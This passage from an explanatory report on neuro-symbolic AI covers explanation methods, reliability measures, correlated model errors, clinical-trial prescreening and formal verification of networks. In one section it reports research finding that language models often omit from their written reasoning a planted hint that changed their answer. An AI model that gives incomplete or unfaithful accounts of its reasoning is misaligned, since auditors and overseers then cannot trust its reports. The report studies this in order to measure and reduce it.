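Applying SHAP to the whole hybrid system produced the shortest explanations, but the pixels it selected were scattered over all the inputs and, in the researchers' view, explained nothing. A short explanation is therefore not necessarily a good one. Using the symbolic part to identify which inputs mattered produced better explanations.

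The guarantees take a lot of computation. Waiting eight minutes for an explanation is fine when investigating a crash, but not when explaining every decision of a car that makes ten a second. The networks were also tiny. The one that read the digits had two hidden layers of ten units each. The purely neural systems were too large for the formal method to handle in a reasonable time. These tests ran on a laptop in 2024, but the networks in real camera systems are much larger.

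The method could help expose swapped concepts. If the car reports a pedestrian as a red light, the pixels that force "red light: yes" will probably lie on the pedestrian, and an auditor who sees them highlighted would notice. However, the method assumes the network reads each concept from a separate input, whereas a dashcam image contains pedestrians and traffic lights together.

Which pixels remain also depends partly on the order in which the search tries to remove them. It removes pixels one at a time for as long as the guarantee holds, so a search that starts at the top tends to leave pixels at the bottom. Paul and colleagues had it try dark pixels and those near the edge first, which gave clearer pictures. The guarantee holds in either order, but some of the resemblance to human reasons comes from the order they chose.

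A minimal explanation can leave out true reasons. If there is both a pedestrian and a red light, either one is enough for "stop", so the explanation will mention only one. A city that used such explanations to count stops for pedestrians would miss some.

### Rules extracted from a network

People write extracted rules to imitate a finished network. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same output as the network. Agiollo and Omicini list it as a transparency metric, and *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) discusses it as a parameter related to trust.

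Fidelity can be high even if the rules explain nothing of interest. Suppose a network refuses 40 of 1,000 loan applicants, or 4%. Here are two sets of rules that imitate it:

| Extracted rules | Cases that match the network | Fidelity | Refusals reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 960 | 96% | 0 of 40 |
| Refuse if debts exceed half of income | 960 | 96% | 30 of 40 |

The second set also refuses 30 people whom the network approved, so the two have the same fidelity. But the first explains none of the refusals, which are the decisions applicants and auditors ask about. Reporting fidelity separately for approvals and refusals would show the difference.

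Even perfect fidelity wouldn't establish that the rules give the real reasons. If the network refuses people from one part of town, nearly all of whom have low incomes, a rule about income could match its decisions closely. Michel–Delétie and Sarker mention the term "fair-washing" for giving fair-looking explanations of biased decisions. A better test would include cases where the two possible reasons would lead to different decisions, such as applicants from that part of town with high incomes. If the network refuses them and the rule doesn't, income was not the real reason.

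### Reasons written by a language model

Hybrid systems that use language models can record reasons in ordinary sentences. Researchers can test whether these reasons are complete by planting a clue in the question and checking whether the reasons mention the clue when the model uses it.

*ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this with small Qwen3 models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. Each model answered every problem twice, first as written and then with an added sentence saying that an authoritative professor had indicated the answer. If the model was wrong the first time and right the second, the hint had presumably made the difference. Sun and colleagues then counted how often the model acknowledged the hint.

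They compared models trained to write ordinary reasoning with models trained to write in fixed sections, including a list of facts and a plan. The table shows the range across the four problem sets:

| Model size | Hint acknowledged, ordinary reasoning | Hint acknowledged, fixed sections |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 48–79% | 73–86% |
| 4 billion | 49–80% | 91–98% |
| 8 billion | 66–89% | 86–97% |

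The models with ordinary reasoning left out the decisive information in 11% to 52% of these cases. The fixed sections helped considerably, but some of the improvement may be superficial. One section requires the model to list everything it will rely on, so it may copy the hint there whether or not the hint influenced the answer. The test also covers only a hint that the researchers planted, while in a real loan decision nobody knows in advance what to look for.

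These models are small and date from 2025, so the percentages may not hold for today's strongest systems. The results still show that a fluent explanation can omit the information that changed the answer, and that training can make such omissions less common.

The labels that Rombach and colleagues propose for audit files would at least warn readers which reasons might be incomplete. The proposal distinguishes three questions an auditor might ask: why the system took this step at this point, what evidence the language model considered, and whether the result satisfied the formal constraints. The process model answers the first and the validation record the third, but the answer to the second is a reconstruction. For the refund claim about Anna's kettle, the labels might look like this:

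| Entry in the record | Label |
|---|---|
| The refund follows from the rule and the facts. | The solver guarantees this. |
| The kettle is faulty. | This is the language model's reading and may be wrong. |
| The message mentions a leak, which counts as a fault. | This is the model's account of its reading and may not be the real reason. |

An auditor with limited time would know to check the second entry against Anna's message. There is no evidence yet on whether the labels would help auditors or whether people would ignore them.

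### Whether readable reasons help people find mistakes

A faithful explanation is of little use if people overlook the mistakes in it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on this, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction and others saw only the result. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, but its predictions were the same.

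Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't use the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, had the same result.

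The readable two-feature model helped people predict its output, but it didn't help them notice when it was wrong, even though they could see the large sum it added for each bathroom.

The two later experiments suggest why. In one, people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those with the readable version corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, the readable model's disadvantage essentially disappeared among people who saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the calculation had distracted people from the unusual apartment.

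The participants were members of the public who worked online for a few dollars, and professional auditors might do better. The findings still suggest two simple precautions. Auditors could look at the image or the customer's message and decide for themselves before reading the trace, and the system could flag cases that differ from most others.

More recent studies have tested written reasoning from language models. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to judge outputs in six formats, from a bare answer to a plan with numbered subproblems. GPT-5 wrote the originals, and the researchers planted one error in each of 42 traces. People preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the preferred formats, they also flagged correct reasoning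 as wrong more often, and they tended to report high trust but little willingness to check.

The study had only 50 participants, so the exact ranking of the formats may not replicate. But what people liked differed from what helped them, which is a reason to be cautious about evaluating explanations with satisfaction surveys. For example, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated summaries and after-the-fact explanations as easier to understand than a model's raw reasoning, but those ratings don't show whether they would have found an error.

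In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), the errors people missed most often were steps left out of the reasoning. This may be because readers fill in a missing step without noticing. People who agreed with the model's answer and trusted it also found fewer errors.

This is a problem for rule-based systems, because some of their most serious mistakes are omissions. The apartment model was wrong because it didn't compare bathrooms with bedrooms, just as the shop's rule can lack the exception for faulty items. In both cases, every line the reader sees can be correct.

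### Few studies test hybrid systems

None of these experiments used a neuro-symbolic system. The reviews by Michel–Delétie and Sarker and by Stan and colleagues found few user studies of such systems. Controlled experiments in which people search a hybrid system's traces for planted errors are even rarer, if any exist. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024), a survey of 191 studies, advises caution about the explainability of these systems even though their logic is often readable.

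Supporters could argue that symbolic traces should do better than the explanations in these experiments. A solver has already checked each step, so readers can concentrate on the facts and rules, and every term has a fixed place in the derivation. This is plausible, but people expected the readable apartment model to help too. Michel–Delétie and Sarker cite research in which explanations helped novices, but not necessarily experts, work with an AI system, and made joint decisions faster but less accurate. An experiment with real auditors would be fairly cheap and would provide much better evidence than either argument.

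### Long proofs and large rule sets

Marra and colleagues call hybrid systems interpretable by design only if the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is limited. The apartment experiments support this condition. People with the readable eight-feature model were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments. By comparison, An and colleagues' system produced 1,467 rules from a single document.

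Longer proofs also cause more false alarms. Suppose an auditor wrongly suspects 1% of correct steps. In a proof with three steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3%. With 100 steps it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After enough false alarms, the auditor may stop following them up.

Designers can avoid much of this by not asking people to read the whole proof. The solver can check the steps, and a formal explanation can pick out the facts that were enough to reach the conclusion. In the Pac-Man mazes, the decision depended on only four or five of the 25 squares on average. An auditor could compare those squares with the original image and leave the shortest-path search to the machine.

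A shorter explanation makes it easier to check the facts the system used, but not to find those it should have used. If the shop's rule lacks the exception for faulty items, the minimal reason for refusing Anna is that 39 days have passed. That reason is faithful and easy to verify, but it omits the leak in her kettle, which appears only in her message.

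## Reliability, or how often the whole system is right

Reliability is the rate at which a system produces correct outcomes under stated conditions. A shop's system can give a faithful reason for refusing Anna's refund and still refuse many other customers by mistake. The conditions matter because a system can do well on one set of cases and fail on another. In *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification*, ChatGPT-4.0 searched 124 tumour-board registrations for patients who qualified for breast cancer trials. Depending on the trial, it found between none and all of the suitable patients, a variation that a single average would have hidden. Only 19 patients qualified for any trial, so chance may explain part of this range, and the model is now old.

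### Repeatability, calibration and robustness

People also use the word "reliability" for three other properties, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They study AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as databases, but their formulas also work for other systems.

To measure repeatability, they run each task several times and score it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. A system that wrongly refuses Anna every time therefore scores 1 for repeatability.

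Calibration means that stated confidence matches results, so that 90% of the decisions made with 90% confidence are right. Rabanser and colleagues group decisions by confidence and calculate:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n/N) × |a − c|, where the sum runs over all groups

Here n is the number of decisions in a group, N is the total number of decisions, a is the share of the group's decisions that are right, and c is the group's average stated confidence. Suppose a system makes 600 decisions with 95% confidence and gets 540 right, and makes 400 with 60% confidence and gets 240 right. The first group is right 90% of the time, five percentage points below its stated confidence, and the second group's accuracy matches its confidence, so the score is 1 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.97. A system that states 90% every time and is right 90% of the time scores a perfect 1, but its confidence doesn't help an auditor choose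 which decisions to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure how often correct decisions have higher confidence than wrong ones.

Robustness means accuracy holds up when the inputs or the surroundings change. The score is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. A system that stays at 50% accuracy scores 1, while one that falls from 95% to 90% scores about 0.95, despite being right far more often.

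Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the combined score for the three properties improved only slightly.

The severity of mistakes also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their combined score for this reason. They calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a constraint and the average severity, which runs from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. But this formula can still hide catastrophic failures. A system that causes low-severity harm in 4% of tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as one that causes high-severity harm in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). An auditor therefore needs to see the probability and the severity separately.

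### Why agreement is weak evidence

In CREST, Gaur and Sheth propose measuring reliability by agreement among models, assuming that each model has learned different things from different training text. Mistakes that the models share undermine this assumption.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes", and each model is wrong 10% of the time:

| | All three err on the same cases | Errors are independent |
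|---|---|---|
| Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) | 1 | 0.64 |
| Cases in which all three agree | 100% | 73% |
| Majority vote is right | 90% | 97.2% |
| Unanimous answers that are right | 90% | 99.9% |

Kappa gives the higher score to the less reliable group.

Real models are often closer to the first column. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority about 95% of the time.

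*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. They would have done so a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so using better models may not make their agreement more informative.

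Disagreement is more useful, because if two models give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one is wrong. That is why requiring three matching translations helped An and colleagues' checker, although it still made some wrong approvals.

### How errors pass through the rules

In a hybrid system, mistakes in the concepts pass through the rules before they affect a decision. If a decision depends on 20 concepts and each is independently right 99% of the time, all 20 are right in 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of cases. The rules determine how many of the other 18% end in a wrong decision.

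Take a clinical trial that admits only patients who meet all 20 of its criteria:

| Patient | What produces a wrong decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all 20 criteria | The system misreads at least one. | 18.2% |
| Fails one criterion | It misreads that one and gets the other 19 right. | 0.83% |
| Fails two criteria | It misreads both and gets the other 18 right. | 0.008% |

Under the rule, a single misreading excludes an eligible patient, but most misreadings don't change the decision for an ineligible one. Suppose 5% of patients are eligible and each of the others fails exactly one criterion. The system then makes the right decision for about 98% of all patients but rejects almost one in five of the eligible ones.

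More generally, misreading a concept changes the decision only if the concept is decisive, meaning that changing it alone would change the label. If misreadings are rare and independent:

probability of a wrong decision ≈ Σ e × d, where the sum runs over all concepts

Here e is how often the extractor misreads a concept, and d is the share of cases in which that concept is decisive. For the car, neither concept is decisive when there is both a pedestrian and a red light, but both are decisive when there is neither. When a system adds digits, every digit is always decisive, so misreading just one makes the sum wrong.

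Misreadings often have a common cause, which can make the whole system more or less reliable. Suppose the extractor misses pedestrians in 1% of the images that contain them, and red lights just as often. If the misses are independent, it misses both in only 0.01% of the images that contain both. If the same fog hides both, the car may drive on in 1% of those images, 100 times as often. In the clinical trial, a common cause would help, because if all 20 kinds of misreading affected the same 1% of patients, 99% of the eligible ones would pass.

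The absorption also depends on keeping the same rule, as the ambulance example from Marconato and colleagues shows.

Designers can reduce errors by letting the rules return "unknown". *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* describes a system in which a language model extracts facts about a patient and a rule engine classifies the patient as eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. In ambiguous cases, the system emails the investigator, extracts the missing facts from the reply and runs the rules again. This helps only if the system recognises that a fact is missing or unclear. The evaluation used invented patients, so it doesn't show how often the system does so in practice.

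### When a system treats concepts as independent

Most probabilistic hybrid systems also assume that the concepts are independent given the input. The extractor outputs one probability for each concept, and the inference layer multiplies them. This takes much less computation than outputting a probability for every combination of concepts, but the system can't represent that two concepts tend to occur together.

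Suppose a foggy image shows either a pedestrian crossing at a red light or an empty road with no red light, and both are equally likely. The correct probability of "stop" is 0.5. If the extractor correctly gives each concept a probability of 0.5, the system computes P(stop) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Lowering both probabilities to 0.29 would correct P(stop) but make the concept probabilities wrong.

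The independence assumption also affects training. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, illustrate this with the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. With independent concepts, the semantic loss is −ln(1 − r × g), where r and g are the probabilities of red and green. It reaches zero only if r or g is zero. Training therefore pushes the network to become certain that one of the lights is off, even if nothing in the data indicates which one. They prove that, for other rules too, the loss is lowest only when the network is certain about enough concepts to satisfy the rule, whatever the values of the rest.

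In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a system to judge whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, were different. The system learned to give the right labels in all 20 runs, but in 11 of them it classified every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Ideally it would be undecided between the correct and swapped classifications. But a system that treats the two digits as independent can only be undecided by giving 0 and 1 equal probability for each digit. All four combinations are then equally likely, so its label is no better than a random guess.

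A second network, which output a probability for each of the four combinations, didn't have this problem. Its loss rewarded it for spreading probability over every combination that fitted the label. It learned to give each of the two readings of two different digits a probability of 0.5 and still got the labels right.

In the 11 runs with swapped digits, the system was confident about both the labels and the digits, but only the labels were right. An auditor would therefore have to check calibration on the concepts as well as on the labels.

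Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) dispute that the assumption does much harm in practice, arguing that the 2024 analysis doesn't reflect typical uses of these systems. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the assumption causes trouble when a problem has reasoning shortcuts, and that the problem used to support this objection has none. They accept that independent concepts can represent the truth if the input fully determines every concept, as a clear image of two digits does. A street scene with a blocked view doesn't meet this condition. Programmers can represent dependence by adding facts to a DeepProbLog program, but they rarely do so on the standard test problems.

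### How many trials it takes to rule out rare failures

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this to 5%:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a system makes no errors in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. A single failure raises that limit to about 4.7/n. Clark and Katz's program for checking translations made no mistakes on 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, so the limit on its error rate for such pairs is about 0.15%.

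Safety-critical fields require much lower failure rates. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners, including an architect of driver-assistance systems who aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars driving nonstop could do it in about four months, but a major software update could make the results obsolete. Rabanser and colleagues cite an even stricter US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours to demonstrate.

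The trials also have to be independent. Most images from a car's camera are nearly identical to the one before, so an hour of driving provides far fewer independent trials than images. Tests of language models can have a similar problem. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when the answers were drawn independently. Links appeared when all the questions in a test run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A thousand questions asked with the same worked examples may therefore provide less evidence than the 3/n formula suggests.

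Engineers can sometimes avoid such long tests by combining two detectors. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. About 30,000 trials without a miss would support the one-in-10,000 rate for each detector. Showing that the misses are independent is difficult. A camera and a radar fail for partly different reasons, which makes independence more plausible, but two neural networks trained on the same images may well miss the same pedestrians.

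### Field trials in cancer research

Several hybrid systems have been field-tested in prescreening, in which hospital staff search health records for patients who might qualify for a clinical trial. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (2026) describes a study, presented by So Hee Ahn of the University of Pennsylvania in October 2026, in which a neuro-symbolic system helped prescreen patients for a national phase III prostate cancer trial. According to the written summary, which gives no figures, the system made prescreening more efficient and the group of eligible patients more diverse.

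According to a registry entry that almost certainly describes the same study, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction*, the researchers planned to include 300 patients at one hospital. A research coordinator would use software from the company Mendel, and the researchers would compare the results with past prescreening for the same trial. The study had no randomised control group, so differences in patients, staff or record-keeping could explain some of the improvement.

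According to BiotechHunter's copy of the entry *Leveraging EA8191 to Assess AI-Augmented EHR Abstraction*, the software ranks patients by how many criteria they meet, and staff then review them. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from misreadings. In the example with 20 criteria, a strict rule would reject 18% of eligible patients, but about 98% of all eligible patients would still appear to meet at least 19 criteria and would rank near the top.

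A randomised trial of Mendel's software provides stronger evidence. According to Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching*, two research coordinators, working either alone or with the software, reviewed 356 records of patients with lung or colorectal cancer. Accuracy was 76.1% with the software and 71.5% without it. In *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*, Parikh, one of the trial's lead researchers, reports that the software's effect varied widely by criterion. It raised accuracy on biomarkers from 81% to 91% but lowered it on ECOG status, a rating of how well patients manage daily life.

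A record took about 37 minutes with or without the software. Parikh attributes this to staff spending less time finding information and more time checking the software's work. They still accepted some of its worst mistakes, and in other areas they doubted it when it was right. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that the software alone was less accurate than the human reviewers. Mendel funded the trial but had no role in its design or analysis. The trial included only two coordinators, so the results may not apply to other staff.

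*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an earlier report by Guido and colleagues, probably from the same project, in which teams of people and AI matched the accuracy of manual review and took much less time. The later trial instead found higher accuracy and no time savings. The same article cites a review of 52 healthcare studies, which found that such teams outperformed both people alone and AI alone less often than expected.

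Massive Bio's own system combines several language models with a knowledge graph about cancer. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports a prospective evaluation of it with 3,804 patients. Oncologists confirmed 17,912 of 23,912 proposed matches between patients and trials, or 75%. The F1 score was 0.82, and median screening time fell from about 120 minutes with manual review to about 30. The evaluation didn't test whether patients benefited.

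Purely neural systems have also done well at this task. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports that RECTIFIER, a language model that retrieves relevant passages from clinical notes, raised the rates of eligibility decisions and enrolment compared with manual screening. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* gives its accuracy as 97.9% to 100% on 13 criteria in a heart failure trial, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff. These figures aren't comparable with the 76.1% for Mendel's software, because the diseases, criteria and records were different. But RECTIFIER's evaluation measured enrolment, which is closer to the purpose of prescreening than accuracy on records.

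A system that judges most criteria correctly can still make at least one mistake for many patients. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports that TrialGPT, another system based on a language model, judged 87.3% of criteria correctly. If its errors were independent and each patient had ten criteria, it would judge all ten correctly for only about 26% of patients.

### Hybrid and neural systems on the same task

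Direct comparisons are more informative, and their results are mixed. Massive Bio reports a sensitivity and specificity of 0.84 for its system, "well above" those of GPT-4o. But Massive Bio sells the system, and GPT-4o is an old model that was given no examples of the task.

Peer and Stabinger's insurance tests compared the hybrid system with a language model that had reasoning turned on. The hybrid was more accurate on travel claims, about as accurate on electronics claims and less accurate on dental claims.

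In An and colleagues' test, the solver-based checker wrongly approved a third as many answers as the language models that judged them without formal logic, but it also approved fewer than half as many right answers. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong approval could do and how many people are available to review the answers that aren't approved.

The neural models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may outperform the hybrids, but a hybrid can also use a newer model to extract its facts. A fair comparison would give both systems the same current model and the same documents, so that they differed only in the rules and the solver.

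## Formal verification, or what can be proved about a hybrid system

Comparisons like these cover only the cases someone tested, and ruling out very rare failures by testing alone is often impractical. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated range. It can cover the rules, the neural network, or the combined system.

### What a proof adds to testing

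A dashcam image of 240 × 320 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 230,400 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, the image has 3^230,400 possible versions, a number with about 110,000 digits. A proof covers all of these versions, including combinations nobody would think to try, whereas testers might try a few million.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a collision-avoidance system that must order a turn whenever another aircraft comes within a set distance. This requirement is easy to write down because distance is a number, but a requirement about pedestrians in a camera image is much harder to specify.

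### Proofs about the rules

To prove that the car's rules never permit "go" at a red light, a solver searches for a counterexample, which is a combination that includes a red light and the label "go" and still satisfies the rules. The solver has proved the claim if it establishes that no counterexample exists.

The same kind of search can find conflicts between rules. If someone adds a rule that the car must never stop on a railway crossing, the solver will find that when the car is on a crossing and there is a red light ahead, the rules require it both to stop and not to stop. Developers can discover this before they train any network. The result doesn't depend on what the extractor outputs, so it is no evidence that the extractor is right.

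### Bounds on a network's output

For the neural network, the usual goal is to prove that the output is robust to small changes in the input. One common method is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each part of the network could have.

A typical neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2 and −1. Its first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and its second between 0.1 and 0.3:

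- The lowest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5.
- The highest possible output is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.

The range from 0.5 to 1.1 then becomes an input to the next layer, and so on until the last layer gives a range for each concept's probability.

The ranges from interval bound propagation are never too narrow, so a proof based on them is valid, but they can be too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later step subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval bound propagation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it doesn't track that the two values are equal. Such errors accumulate over many layers, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network is unstable.

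Exact methods avoid this problem but take far longer. Guo and colleagues note that the difficulty grows exponentially with the network's depth and width, so these methods can't verify large language models unless researchers simplify the models considerably.

### Bounds on the decision

The ranges for the concepts can continue through the inference layer. Suppose the analysis of the network shows that, for every image in the stated range, the red-light probability stays between 0.85 and 0.95 and the pedestrian probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Raising either one raises P(stop), so the limits are easy to find:

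| | Red light | Pedestrian | P(stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.85 | 0.1 | 1 − 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.865 |
| Highest | 0.95 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.965 |

If the car stops whenever P(stop) is above 0.5, this proves it stops for every image in the range. The true range of P(stop) may be narrower, because the two concepts may not reach their lowest probabilities on the same image.

With more complicated rules, it may not be obvious whether raising a concept's probability raises or lowers the result. The highest and lowest results still occur where each probability is at one end of its range, but finding them can mean trying every combination of ends, and each additional concept doubles the number of combinations.

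Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* that no efficient method is likely to find the exact limits for every set of rules, so they use intervals too. They compile the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, then attach it to the network as if it were a few more layers. This lets existing tools for verifying networks process the whole system.

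They first tested this on sums of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.001. The table shows the share of sums that they proved robust, compared with a version that calculated the inference layer's limits exactly:

| Digits in the sum | Intervals throughout | Exact limits for the inference layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 81.3% |
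| 5 | 76.7% | 78.3% |

Using intervals lost very little precision and saved a lot of time. When the pixels could change by up to 0.01, the exact version didn't finish a single sum of five or six digits in 72 hours. A solver that analyses networks exactly took an average of 314 seconds per image on the digit-reading network alone.

### A driving requirement on real images

Manginas and colleagues then applied the method to frames from ROAD-R, the dataset of driving videos. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose between braking and accelerating. The requirement was that the vehicle brakes if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it always does exactly one of the two actions. Each analysis took about 0.09 seconds, but the results depended heavily on how much the pixels could change:

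| Largest change to a pixel value | Frames proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, one brightness step in an ordinary image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The method failed on every frame at a quarter of that, and a raindrop on the lens changes pixels far more. Manginas and colleagues expect that the method could handle much larger changes if networks were trained to be easy to verify.

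The requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares one network's output with the other's. The probability that it holds is:

P(requirement holds) = brake + (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front) × accelerate

Suppose the light is red, but the detector gives probabilities of only 0.05 to "red light" and 0.05 to "car in front", while the other network gives 0.9 to "accelerate" and 0.1 to "brake". The calculated probability of satisfying the rule to brake for a red light or a car in front is 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 0.91. If this stays above 0.5 for all small changes to the image, the frame counts as robust, although the car is about to run a red light. The proof establishes that the two networks' outputs are consistent with each other, even though both are wrong here.

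*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that verification tools can now handle networks of the size that vehicles use for some control and perception tasks. Newer methods give probabilistic guarantees for networks that label every part of an image. These guarantees depend on statistical assumptions about the inputs, so they are weaker than a proof that covers every input. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) notes that guarantees for neural networks often rely on simplified assumptions or require a lot of computation.

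### Who defines a pedestrian?

To prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, someone has to define "pedestrian" in terms of the pixels that the network receives. Faster verification methods would not solve this more basic problem. The definition would have to cover people of every size and posture, in any clothing and light, including those half hidden behind parked vans. Anyone who could write such a definition could program a detector directly, without machine learning, as Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*.

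They propose using a second neural network as the definition. This "specification network" does nothing but recognise stop signs, and the requirement becomes: if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network must slow down. The proof works as follows:

1. A program translates both networks into equations, with a variable for the output of each neuron.
2. It adds the condition that the specification network detects a stop sign and the driving network doesn't slow down.
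3. A solver looks for an image that satisfies all of this. If it finds one, that image is a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the requirement holds for every possible image.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with three kinds of requirement. A classifier had to agree with a specification network about a particular digit or sign, it had to be confident about any image that resembles the training data, or two networks had to give nearly the same outputs. The networks had at most three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each, and the traffic signs were only 16 × 16 pixels. The solver had 30 minutes for each of 2,200 tasks and ran out of time only once.

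Nearly all the answers were counterexamples. The only requirement that held was agreement about traffic signs, which accounts for 50 of the 2,200 tasks. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to meet any of the requirements, and they think the low resolution explains the successful proofs. The proofs could also have succeeded because the specification network never detects a stop sign. The requirement would then be true automatically, since there would never be a sign to slow down for, so this possibility is worth checking in any proof of this kind.

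When Xie and colleagues searched all possible images for counterexamples, the solver tended to return random noise. They then used a specification network to restrict the search to images resembling the training data, and the solver found recognisable digits that the classifier handled badly, which can teach developers more than noise can.

The main weakness of the proof as a safety claim is that it inherits the specification network's errors. If that network fails to recognize people in wheelchairs, the car can drive at them without violating the proven requirement. Xie and colleagues recommend training the two networks on different data, preferably with different designs, and suggest that regulators could supply specification networks. Marconato and colleagues raise the same concern about proofs that rely on a hybrid system's own concepts.

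A supporter could reply that such a proof is still worth having. If the car provably stops whenever the specification network detects a pedestrian, it can fail to stop for a pedestrian only when that network misses one, so the network's miss rate is an upper limit on the car's failure rate. People still have to measure the miss rate by testing, and they could instead test the car directly on the same images. But they can reuse the specification network for other cars, and when the manufacturer updates the driving network, a new proof can replace a new round of tests.

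This is an advantage, though so far only for very small networks. It also changes what the proof can support. Combined with a measurement, the proof can support the claim that the car fails to stop for at most one pedestrian in 10,000 in conditions like those of the test, but not that it always stops for pedestrians.

In 2022 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning to develop hybrid systems together with evidence that people can rely on them. Its planned test case was a reconnaissance mission in a crowded city. A full proof about such a mission would need formal definitions of the people and vehicles in the city, which is the same difficulty on a larger scale.

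### Ordinary software

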